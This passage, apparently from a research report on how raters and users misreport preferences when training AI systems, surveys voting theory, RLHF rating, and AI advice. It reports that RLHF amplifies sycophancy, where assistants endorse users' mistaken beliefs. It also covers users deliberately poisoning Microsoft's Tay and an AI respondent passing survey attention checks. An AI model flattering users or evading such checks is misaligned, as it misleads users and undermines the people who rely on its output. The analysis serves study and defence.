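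People training an AI can also exaggerate their preferences. In the second ultimatum-game experiment, trainers appear to have rejected more $4 offers than the control group did, although the researchers classed $4 as fair. Some trainers may have sincerely wanted the AI to offer $5, while others may have found $4 acceptable but rejected it to push future offers up, which would be a strategic misreport. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so the results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

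The third motive is to gain at other people's expense. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, a 2025 paper by Treiman, Ho and Kool, reports an experiment in which some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. By accepting low offers, they could have earned more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they still rejected unfair offers. The researchers concluded that people were relying on intuition rather than calculation, so some may never have noticed the opportunity.

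Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions influenced an algorithm. People made more selfish choices when their influence was more diluted, and the algorithms learned to favor such choices. They found that changes in incentives couldn't explain this. The result complicates the negligibility argument, which assumes that people with little influence report honestly. But the selfish choices may have been the more honest ones, if people with more influence were acting less selfishly than they normally would.

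Some people enjoy spoiling a model. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users deliberately trained it to be racist and antisemitic. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, as Treiman and colleagues recount. Tay shows that users can corrupt a shared system, but not what fraction of users would try.

### Measuring the rate in a shared model

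No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many raters or chatbot users distort their feedback to steer a deployed model that other people also use. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied how contributors to the photography site Unsplash reacted when their work became training data for commercial AI. However, these contributors supplied photographs rather than reports of how they wanted an AI to behave.

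Researchers could measure the rate of misreporting in an experiment, but they would need to know what each participant really wanted, and asking is unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose between pairs of written answers and were sometimes shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps. It is therefore safer to induce preferences by paying participants according to the result, so that researchers know which result each person should want.

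The experiment could work as follows:

1. Assign 60% of participants an ideal boldness of 0.3 and the other 40% an ideal of 0.7. Pay each person $10, minus 10 cents for every hundredth of the scale between her ideal and the assistant's final setting.
2. Tell half the groups that the setting will be the mean of their reports, and the other half that it will be the median.
3. Use groups of 40, 400 and 4,000 people, and tell participants how large their group is.
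4. At each size, subtract the share of exaggerated reports under the median from the share under the mean.

Nobody can gain by exaggerating when reports are combined by taking the median (or the lower of the two middle reports when their number is even), so any exaggeration there reflects confusion, boredom or spite. If people exaggerate more when reports are averaged, the extra exaggeration is probably strategic. Researchers would have to examine individual reports to detect it, because exaggerations in opposite directions largely cancel out in the mean, which is 0.46 if everyone is honest and 0.40 if everyone reports the end of the scale nearest their true view.

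When the AI takes the mean of everyone's reports, a person who reports the end of the scale nearest her ideal, instead of the ideal itself, moves the result by 0.3 divided by the size of the group. She gains 7.5 cents in a group of 40, 0.75 cents in a group of 400 and less than a tenth of a cent in a group of 4,000. If the negligibility argument is right, strategic exaggeration will fall as the gain shrinks. If exaggeration is as common among 4,000 people as among 40, people are probably following a rule of thumb, and a large group won't make them report honestly.

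With 400 people for each rule and group size, researchers would detect a fall from 40% to 30% about 85% of the time. The groups of 4,000 need far more participants, so the whole experiment would take 9,600 people and about $80,000 in payments. This assumes that everyone reports once, without seeing any results. If participants could react to earlier results, their reports would no longer be independent, and researchers would need many groups of each size.

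Two additions would help separate the motives. Researchers could pay some participants a flat fee and tell them which setting would be best for the strangers who will use the assistant. If these participants exaggerate, they aren't doing it for their own gain. Other participants could see how much their report would harm people on the opposite side. If they exaggerate less than participants who don't see this, some people are reluctant to gain at others' expense once they notice they are doing it.

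A version closer to RLHF would replace the scale with comparisons of two answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is a useful precedent because it collected comparisons in a setting with known correct scores for everything participants judged. One experiment showed participants information based on these scores, and others trained participants to judge by a particular standard. With payments tied to known scores, researchers could identify every comparison that went against a participant's assigned preference.

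Paying people to prefer an outcome may also make them more calculating than ordinary users, as the difference between Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory and campus results suggests. A developer should therefore also compare the two rules among its own users, whose preferences are real, and record who opens the explanation of the rule, since people who never read it can't respond to it.

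## Adjusting for AI assistants that make strategy cheaper

Most of the people in these studies decided what to report without an AI's help. To misreport well, a person may have to learn the aggregation rule, predict what others will report, work out which false report would help her, and get other people to join in. All of this takes effort and the expected gain is usually tiny, so many people don't bother. An AI assistant makes some of these steps much easier but barely helps with others.

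AI advice on how to misreport matters least when a developer averages ratings, because the best lie is already obvious. In the earlier 70/30 example, the average is about 0.57 if 39% of users exaggerate and 0.60 in equilibrium, so the advice would raise the average by only about 0.03 above what it might be anyway. Such advice could matter more with rankings, where a helpful lie is harder to find.

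### Learning the rule and predicting other reports

An assistant can explain a published rule in seconds. Voters in Dresden relied on newspapers and parties to learn about an obscure rounding rule, but today they could paste the electoral law into a chat. An assistant can't explain a rule that the developer keeps secret, but it may still guess, and many users could then misreport based on the same wrong guess.

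Predicting other people's reports remains difficult even with an assistant, because it has no polls of AI ratings to look up. Kube and Puppe's participants manipulated far more often once they had seen the other votes, so a developer that shows running totals during a consultation loses the protection this difficulty provides.

### Finding a lie that works

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed using the difficulty of this calculation as a defense. Voters can sometimes gain by lying under almost every voting rule, but perhaps some rules make those lies too hard to find. In their setup, which *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014) summarizes, the manipulators know the rule and every honest vote, and must find ballots that make their candidate win. Under some rules this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed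 can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The defense fails when one person ranks a few options. There are only 6 ways to rank three options and 120 to rank five, so an assistant that can run a short program can try them all almost instantly. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) notes that, in general, a single voter's problem can't be computationally hard if the number of options is fixed. With twenty options there are 2.4 quintillion rankings, which is far too many to try.

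NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, and most cases may be much easier. Walsh tested this for coalitions under the veto rule, in which the option with the fewest vetoes wins. Votes had different weights, much as users who rate more often have more influence. A coalition that wants option C to win only has to decide how to divide its vetoes between A and B.

Suppose the other voters' vetoes weigh 10 against A, 4 against B and 12 against C, and a coalition that wants C to win also wins ties. It must add at least 2 to A's total and 8 to B's. If its three members have weights of 5, 3 and 2, the only division that works is for the member with weight 2 to veto A and the others to veto B. Finding such an exact division can take a very long time when there are many members with finely varying weights. But if the weights are 6, 5 and 4, any one member can veto A while the other two veto B.

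Real coalitions will usually have either this kind of slack or no chance at all. When a coalition is large enough to matter, chance differences among the other votes are so big that its total weight is rarely close to the minimum it needs. Walsh simulated 10,000 elections for each combination of settings, and an efficient algorithm solved all of them with little search, even when the coalition had about √n members and its success was most uncertain.

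Hard cases appeared only in an artificial deadlock. Everyone outside the coalition vetoed C, and the coalition had exactly twice their total weight, so it had to split its vetoes perfectly evenly. Adding one outsider who vetoed at random made the problem easy again, if the outsider's vote weighed about as much as a coalition member's.

Some researchers didn't accept that such results defeated the defense. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) warned that the theoretical models behind "easy on average" claims didn't fully support them. It also argued for relying on hardness because software agents have neither human intuition nor the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. Language models still can't solve the worst cases quickly, but a user who wants to shift a choice among three or four behaviors won't face those cases.

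It is not known whether language models choose good lies without running a search. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed study that had measured this. They designed a direct test in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* but reported no results for any model. The test has 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, and it covers five voting rules. A model sees its assigned preferences and the other four ballots, then submits its own, and a program checks every possible ballot to see whether a lie would have helped.

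In half the elections, a voter can gain by lying. A random ballot would find such a lie in 22% of them, so a model has to beat 22% to show any skill. One version of the prompt asks for the best possible result, and another reminds the model that honest voting is important. Since a model with a coding tool could copy the checking program, the more interesting result may be how often models lie when nobody has asked them to.

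### Letting an AI answer the survey

An assistant can also save people the work of reporting. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than maintaining a credible account with a survey company over time. They also distinguish an AI that completes surveys from a person who uses one to help with the wording. One of the group works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

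The measured rate of AI-written survey responses is low so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human. The study also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The detection tool had correctly classified all 249 surveys in a trial, about half of them completed by AI. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result.

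In the hypothetical consultation of 1,000 people, a rate of 1% would mean ten such responses, too few to matter much even if they all agreed. A rate of 16% would mean 160, five times the 32 extra votes that decide about two thirds of fair-coin votes. But the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Careless answers like these are less likely to all favor the same option.

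More people seem to be using AI to help with their own answers. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. Suppose 13 of the 40 paid raters ask the same chatbot which of two answers is better and all copy its choice. If the other 27 choose by coin toss, the chatbot's choice wins about 99% of the time.

### Writing to regulators

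Public comments on proposed regulations resemble feedback on a written AI rule, since officials read the arguments rather than just count votes. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about their letters.

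CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign, so the case isn't good evidence about AI. It does show how hard it is to verify comments after they arrive in bulk.

Better evidence exists on what AI-written comments contain. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked several models to comment on proposals from 558 US rulemakings, then compared the output with what people had submitted. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim by a real commenter. About 30% of human claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 5% of GPT-5 mini's. If many people submitted such drafts without much editing, officials would see milder and more uniform opinions than people hold. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

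### Delegates that vote for people

An AI delegate goes further than an adviser by casting the vote itself. To test how accurately one might do this, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, short profiles of 5,141 Americans and asked it to predict their votes in the 2020 presidential election. The profiles included race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The model predicted about 85% of the votes correctly.

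The model's mistakes did not cancel out. The predicted Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, so the predicted gender gap was more than three times the real one. Asking again didn't help, because the model gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of people. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced the largest gender error by 42% without significantly reducing accuracy.

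The overall vote share was off by 3.1 points, or 31,000 votes in an electorate of a million. If 15% of a million delegates made independent mistakes that were equally likely to favor either side, the typical net error would be only about 390 votes. A delegate that knows more about its user may do better. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research in which more personal context made predictions more accurate and less biased.

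Even a well-informed assistant needs instructions about whose judgment to follow. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had models vote on policy proposals for people described in written profiles. On at least one proposal, a model's vote changed when it was instructed to act as a trustee, who looks after a person's long-term interests, instead of a delegate. A company's choice of default between these roles could therefore change a great many votes at once.

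### Common advice as coordination

A shared assistant could have its largest effect on coordination. A campaign has to find supporters and overcome the free-rider problem, but people who ask the same assistant the same question can end up reporting alike without knowing about each other.

If 1% of 1,000,000 users follow the same recommendation, they submit 10,000 reports that favor the same side, ten times the square-root threshold of 1,000. If everyone else votes by coin toss, those 10,000 reports decide practically every vote. If support for caution is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, they decide about 5% of votes, and they can't overturn a 55–45 result.

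The effective number of raters also measures the damage. It falls from 1,000,000 to about 9,900 if the 10,000 followers count as one rater with a weight of 10,000. A larger pool doesn't fix this, because 1% of 100 million users is a million people, which is 100 times the square root of the pool's size.

One percent is a reasonable assumption. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, as did 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes American voters doing this. But people may ask for advice without following it.

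The example's weak point is that everyone gets the same recommendation, since a good assistant would give different advice to people who want different things. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) measured how far an assistant does this in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them, and told it to recommend a party to each person. For comparison, they matched each voter to the closest party using experts' ratings of party positions.

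Gemini and the expert method agreed for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29%, compared with 19% under the expert method, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2% instead of 5%. If 10,000 people followed Gemini's advice, the AfD would get about 1,000 more votes than if they followed the expert method. That bias is about as large as the square-root threshold, but only a tenth of what 10,000 identical recommendations would produce.

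People who follow slanted advice in good faith aren't misreporting strategically, and they may not know that their reports differ from their preferences. They can move a result as much as a coalition of the same size, but a developer looking for strategic motives would miss them.

### When AI help might improve the reports

The best-supported argument for AI help is that an assistant may express people's preferences more accurately than they do themselves. For just over half of the voters in Atkinson and Saproza's study, Gemini's recommendation fitted their stated views better than their actual vote did. It fitted worse for about 12%. People with the least interest in politics gained the most. These figures cover only three issues, and voters may have had other good reasons for their choices.

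An assistant might also refuse to help someone misreport. There is no direct evidence on this yet, though Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' test could provide some. Experience with a related restriction isn't encouraging. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend political candidates even when asked, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed.

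The evidence so far suggests that assistants don't help opposing groups equally, so the groups' efforts may not offset each other. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), tested four chatbots before a national election and found that the same two parties ranked first in over 56% of cases. Some other parties almost never did, even when the user's stated views matched theirs exactly. In the rulemaking test, most models' outputs agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labor unions, and telling the models to write as particular groups didn't remove the skew.

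Even if AI assistants helped both sides equally, the result wouldn't necessarily match the one from honest reports. In the earlier examples, burying by both sides lifted the least-liked option into second place, and exaggeration by both sides still moved the average.

A developer can estimate the size of the problem before a consultation by putting its questions to the most popular assistants, using invented users with a realistic mix of views. Suppose the assistants recommend the cautious option ten percentage points more often than those views justify. If 100,000 of a million participants ask an assistant and half of them follow its advice, the cautious option gains about 5,000 votes.

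## Testing for conformity and preference falsification

Some people misreport their preferences without caring how this affects the assistant. A paid rater might privately prefer a blunt answer but mark the hedged one as better because the supervisor who checks her work seems to like hedging. She benefits from pleasing the supervisor whether or not her rating changes the assistant, so the argument that people with little influence have little reason to misreport doesn't apply to her.

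The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" and wrote a book about it, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his definitions, as quoted by the economics website Econlib, a private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what she conveys to others. She falsifies her preference when she chooses a public one that differs from her private one.

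In Kuran's account, a person deciding what to say weighs the effect on the result, the effect on her reputation and the satisfaction of speaking her mind. In a large group, her effect on the result almost vanishes, so her choice depends mainly on the other two. Adding people therefore almost removes the strategic motive but leaves the social one as strong as before. Suppose a rater expects each rating that departs from her colleagues' to cost her 10 cents in future work. She expects to lose the same amount whether the pool has 40 people or a million. The strategic user in the earlier example gained 75 cents by exaggerating in the smaller pool but only 0.003 cents in the larger one.

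Stated opinion can also change suddenly. Imagine ten raters who see one another's ratings and all privately think the assistant hedges too much. Each will mark down a hedged answer only after a certain number of colleagues have done so. Those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls this list a threshold sequence. The first rater marks the answer down, nobody follows, and 90% of the ratings favor hedging. If one of the raters with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1 instead, that rater would follow the first, then a third would join them, and so on until all ten had marked it down.

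Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. A developer who saw ratings swing from 90% to zero might conclude that people had changed their minds about hedging, when only one person had become slightly more willing to rate honestly.

### Why a larger pool doesn't remove shared errors

If raters' errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the number of raters n grows. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the sum of n errors includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

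variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of raters, which earlier allowed for unequal weights, is then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between raters | 40 raters | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 38 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 91 | 100 |
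| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice between two people, but it means a million raters provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones. A pool of 40 loses a much smaller share of its information.

The table assumes that everyone's errors are correlated with everyone else's, but they may be correlated only within groups, such as people who work for the same contractor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which makes the effective number of raters about 48. Hiring more people into the same five groups could never raise it above 50, but hiring from new groups could. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so 0.1 and 0.01 are both guesses.

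A developer can average out correlated noise, but not a constant bias, by collecting ratings at different times. If raters have all just read a news story about an overdose, they may lean toward caution this month but not next month. If the developer's guidelines praise caution, they push ratings the same way every month.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of a constant bias. If a fifth of ratings are made under conditions that raise the chance of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, regardless of the number of raters or the correlation. They suggest that stressful work makes raters favor emotionally validating answers. That is so far only a hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any shared pressure.

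When a question divides people evenly, the random error in the average is typically about 8 percentage points with 40 independent raters, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.05 with a million. A 3-point bias would be hard to see with 40 raters, but with a million it would be 60 times the random error. If 51% of users really prefer the bold behavior, a 3-point bias toward caution lowers the reported share to 48%, and a million-user vote comes out wrong practically every time. High agreement among raters doesn't rule out such a bias, because a bias they all share doesn't make them disagree.

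### How much people hide in surveys

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments to estimate how large such biases are. List experiments let people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. Researchers give half the participants a list of harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

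In one reviewed study from Kenya, the control list had four items about the 2007 election campaign, such as having seen posters, and the average count was 1.73. Adding "you voted for a party or politician because they gave you money" raised it to 1.96, which implies that about 23% had done so, far more than admitted it when asked directly. Adding a statement about merely receiving money implied about 20%. That estimate should be at least as high as the first, since anyone who voted a certain way because they were given money must have received it, so the discrepancy shows how noisy the method is.

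Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases from 92 papers. The table uses the corrected figures from *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* where they differ from the originals. A positive number means that people claimed something too often when asked directly.

| Topic | Studies | Average bias, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | 21 | +14.2 |
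| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | 13 | −8 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8.4 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 |
| Prejudice against gay people | 16 | −1.0 |
| Favorable views of gay people | 5 | −1.8 |

The biases are mostly under 10 points, and those for prejudice can't be distinguished from zero, which surprised the researchers. These are averages, and individual studies varied widely. List experiments are also imprecise, so the review can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics but not smaller ones, and a 5-point bias could reverse many close votes.

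Blair and colleagues argue that this kind of bias occurs only if the respondent has some person or group in mind, thinks they can find out her answer and prefer a particular one, and expects bad consequences for not giving it. A paid rater can easily meet all four conditions, because her employer sees every rating, publishes guidelines and decides whether she gets more work. Someone pressing thumbs-down alone at home probably meets none of them. The million-user process may therefore have less preference falsification than the pool of 40, but because of privacy rather than averaging.

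### One visible upvote

That privacy disappears if users can see how others have rated. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote.

According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment the researchers had left alone. Final ratings for the artificially upvoted comments were 25% higher on average. An artificial downvote also attracted more downvotes, but upvotes from readers defending the comment more than offset them. The upvote effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

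*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) concludes that the fake votes worked at least partly by changing people's opinions, and reports little evidence that they attracted a different set of voters. People may have sincerely come to like the comments more, so the trial measures conformity in a broad sense and doesn't show that anyone hid a private view.

Visible ratings also undermine the earlier estimates of one person's influence, which assumed that one person's report doesn't change anyone else's. If an early vote for caution makes each of 1,000 later voters one percentage point more likely to choose caution, it adds ten more votes on average. A group that wanted to steer the result would therefore benefit from voting first.

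### Pressure on paid raters

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that developers collecting preference data often use an external rubric, whereas raters for the dataset it describes were told to rely "solely on your own opinion". A paid rater who follows a rubric isn't falsifying her preferences, because applying the rubric is her job. But the developer would be wrong to treat her ratings as evidence of what people want.

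Rules that reward agreement are more worrying. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, compared each online worker's labels with the majority label of the seven others who had labeled the same post, and discarded the labels of anyone who matched less than 25% of the time. The researchers were trying to catch people who labeled posts without reading them, and low agreement is a sensible sign of that when most posts have a clear answer.

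The same rule could penalize honest raters on matters of taste. Suppose 70% of raters prefer cautious answers about medicines, and a rater in the minority always marks the bold answer as better. She will match the majority of seven random colleagues only about 13% of the time, but would match it 87% of the time if she marked the cautious answer instead. If half the minority does the same, the recorded split goes from 70–30 to 85–15, whatever the size of the pool. An honest rater is at much less risk if such questions are a small part of her work, because she can make up her score on the easy ones.

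*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's work on InstructGPT filtered workers by agreement, but Anthropic's early RLHF research didn't. Where projects do filter, the direct effect may be tiny. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), low agreement was one permitted reason for excluding contractors who graded documents. The team excluded one person, and including her 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. That comparison can't show whether the other 46 graders adjusted their answers to avoid exclusion.

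There is no good estimate of how many paid raters do. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and concluded that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of honest judgment to avoid losing money. This supports the mechanism but doesn't supply a rate. The closest recent experiments concern tasks with right answers, and they found less conformity than one might fear:

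- In *Collab* (2026), people marking signs of fakery in videos could see one another's labels. Over time they replaced vague labels with more specific ones, when simple copying would have left the vague ones in place. The researchers call for a stricter test of conformity, for example one in which some people see others' labels only after adding their own.
- In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking labels suggested by an AI showed a weak tendency to let errors through, which saved them work. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

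The second result matters for developers who show raters an AI's verdict first, because raters who accept the same wrong suggestion all make the same error.

### How training enlarges a shared lean

Raters can also share a bias without any pressure from an employer. For example, many people like answers that agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed what happens when a user states a mistaken belief and raters are slightly biased toward answers that endorse it. Those answers then get a higher average score than corrections, so training makes endorsements more common.

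This can turn a small preference among raters into a large one in the assistant. Suppose raters prefer endorsement in 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. The scoring model rates endorsement about 0.12 points higher than the alternative, and training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.12β), where β again measures how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. If the assistant originally endorsed the mistake half the time, it will do so 53% of the time when β is 1 and 77% when β is 10. An assistant that was already confident of the facts changes far less. If it originally endorsed the mistake 1% of the time, a β of 10 raises that to about 3%.

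This doesn't always happen when a majority favors endorsement, because the scoring model weights lopsided defeats heavily. Suppose an endorsement wins 60% of its comparisons with each of nine possible corrections but only 1% of those with a tenth, unusually good one. It wins 54% overall, yet the corrections have a higher average score.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each question they generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available scoring models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, endorsements scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers rose, endorsement became more common on these questions and less common on the rest, so selection made the model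 more truthful on most questions.

It is less clear why raters would lean toward endorsement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this tendency is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. If so, thumbs ratings should show it more than the judgments of paid raters who read strangers' questions. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 would fit this explanation, but it is one case with several possible causes.

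They also worked out a remedy that subtracts just enough from the score of each answer endorsing a mistake that training can't make such answers more common. It requires software that reliably recognizes these answers, and they haven't tested this minimal version in training.

### Checks a developer can run

The simplest check is to randomly assign some ratings to be made in private and others in view of colleagues. If 60% favor the cautious answer in private and 70% do in public, being watched or seeing other ratings accounts for the 10 points. With 1,000 people split into two groups and answering one question each, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points. With only 40 raters, the developer should have each person rate many answers under both conditions. The public ratings should be collected in many separate groups, because people who see the same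 ratings can all shift in the same direction by chance.

A difference between private and visible ratings might mean that raters learned something from their colleagues. To find out, the developer can make the first visible rating random, as Muchnik et al. did, because raters who follow a random rating have learned nothing about the answer's quality. If private and visible ratings match, colleagues aren't swaying the ratings, but both sets may still contain a bias from the guidelines. The developer could test for that by withholding the guidelines from a random half of the raters.

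For ratings to be private, even the supervisor must be unable to link them to raters. This conflicts with the earlier advice to look for raters who mark down every bold answer, because that requires knowing who submitted each rating. A developer could keep names on most ratings and remove them from a random sample.

A list experiment can estimate how many raters have given the answer they thought was expected instead of the one they thought was better. Half the raters would get a list of ordinary statements, such as "I usually work in the evening", and the other half would get the same list plus "I have chosen an answer I thought was worse because the project seemed to want it". Raters would report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.8 for the shorter list and 2.1 for the longer one, about 30% of raters have done it. If only 10% say so when asked directly,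 about another 20% are hiding it.

The drawback of a list experiment is noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that it needs about 14 times as many people as a direct question for the same precision. Its typical error is about 4 points with 2,000 people, which works out at about 6 points with 1,000 and 0.2 with a million. With 40 raters, the error would be about 29 points, making the method useless. For small pools, Blair and colleagues suggest methods such as secret ballots, which protect people from an interviewer or bystander without adding noise.

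Asking raters the same question more than once tests their consistency, but it won't catch preference falsification, because a rater who gives the expected answer every time is perfectly consistent. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, though she probably had no private preference to falsify. In their other dataset, the least consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, so their errors didn't cancel out. Excluding those annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

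A rater's later choices might show whether she misreported her preference. Suppose 70% of raters say the cautious assistant is better, and a month later the developer lets them pick either version for their own use, without recording who picks which. If only 50% pick the cautious one, the ratings probably overstated its appeal. Some of the gap could come from honest answers, since a person may want strangers to get warnings that she doesn't need herself. To estimate how much, the developer can ask a random half of the raters which version they would want for themselves, and the other half which they would want for everyone.

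## Deciding whether strategic reports harm the outcome

A strategic misreport can change a result for the better. Suppose 100 raters vote on how an assistant should handle risky medical questions, and the option with the most votes wins. Each row shows how much a group of raters values each option, from 0 to 1:

| Raters | *Answer* | *Caution* | *Refuse* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
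| 35 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total value | 54 | 67 | 25 |

If everyone votes honestly, *answer* wins with 40 votes. If six supporters of *refuse* vote for *caution* instead, *caution* wins by 41 to 40, and the total value rises from 54 to 67. The 25 supporters of *refuse* like *caution* almost as much as their favorite, but they could not express this on an honest ballot.

If they valued *caution* at only 0.1, its total would be 49.5 and switching would do harm. But they would also be less inclined to switch, at least if they thought *refuse* had some chance or disliked abandoning it. Strategic votes can therefore reflect how strongly people feel. Voters who stay loyal to a favorite can get a worse outcome than if they had voted strategically, as many French voters did when they stuck with a third candidate in a runoff.

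### Simulated elections

*The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) simulated elections with 2,001 voters and three options. Strategic voters had a noisy estimate of each option's support and voted to maximize their expected gain. When each person had one vote, the option with the highest total value won considerably more often if people voted strategically. Under approval voting, where people can vote for as many options as they like, that option usually won whether or not voters were strategic.

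Some of the simulations included one second choice that people liked a lot and another that they barely tolerated. In one set of these simulations, which used approval voting, about 87% of the voters who ranked the well-liked option second voted for it, compared with about 12% of those who ranked the barely tolerated option second.

The benefit shrank when voters switched just because they thought their favorite had no chance. They then helped second choices they hardly liked, and their votes no longer showed how strongly they felt. Results were very good again when voters had some idea how strongly others felt and switched only to an option they liked at least moderately.

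Pooled comparisons of AI answers can work like a Borda count, so *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) is more directly relevant. Its simulations had 201 voters, and every ranking of the three options was equally likely. A voter could rank her second choice last or first, and did so if the expected gain exceeded a threshold. About 60% of voters were strategic when the threshold was zero, but only 10–12% were at the threshold Lehtinen considered most realistic, which is close to the 10.9% measured in Britain.

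Strategic voting made the best option win more often in nearly every case. The exception was when voters acted on any expected gain, however small, and no option was much more popular as a second choice than the others. Lehtinen attributes the improvement to widely liked options attracting many strategic votes and losing few.

The simulations left out coalitions, and voters didn't anticipate one another's strategies. The verdict also depends on counting how strongly voters feel. Strategic voting under Borda made results worse by another common standard, which favors the option that would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. Lehtinen replies that feelings strong enough to change how people vote should count when we judge the outcome.

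### When only some people are strategic

Lehtinen warns that under many voting rules, the benefit of strategic voting can shrink or turn into a loss if only some types of voters do it. Borda count was fairly robust to this in the simulations. Results got only slightly worse when one of the six types of voters stayed honest, because voters of any one type sometimes gain by raising their second choice and sometimes by lowering it.

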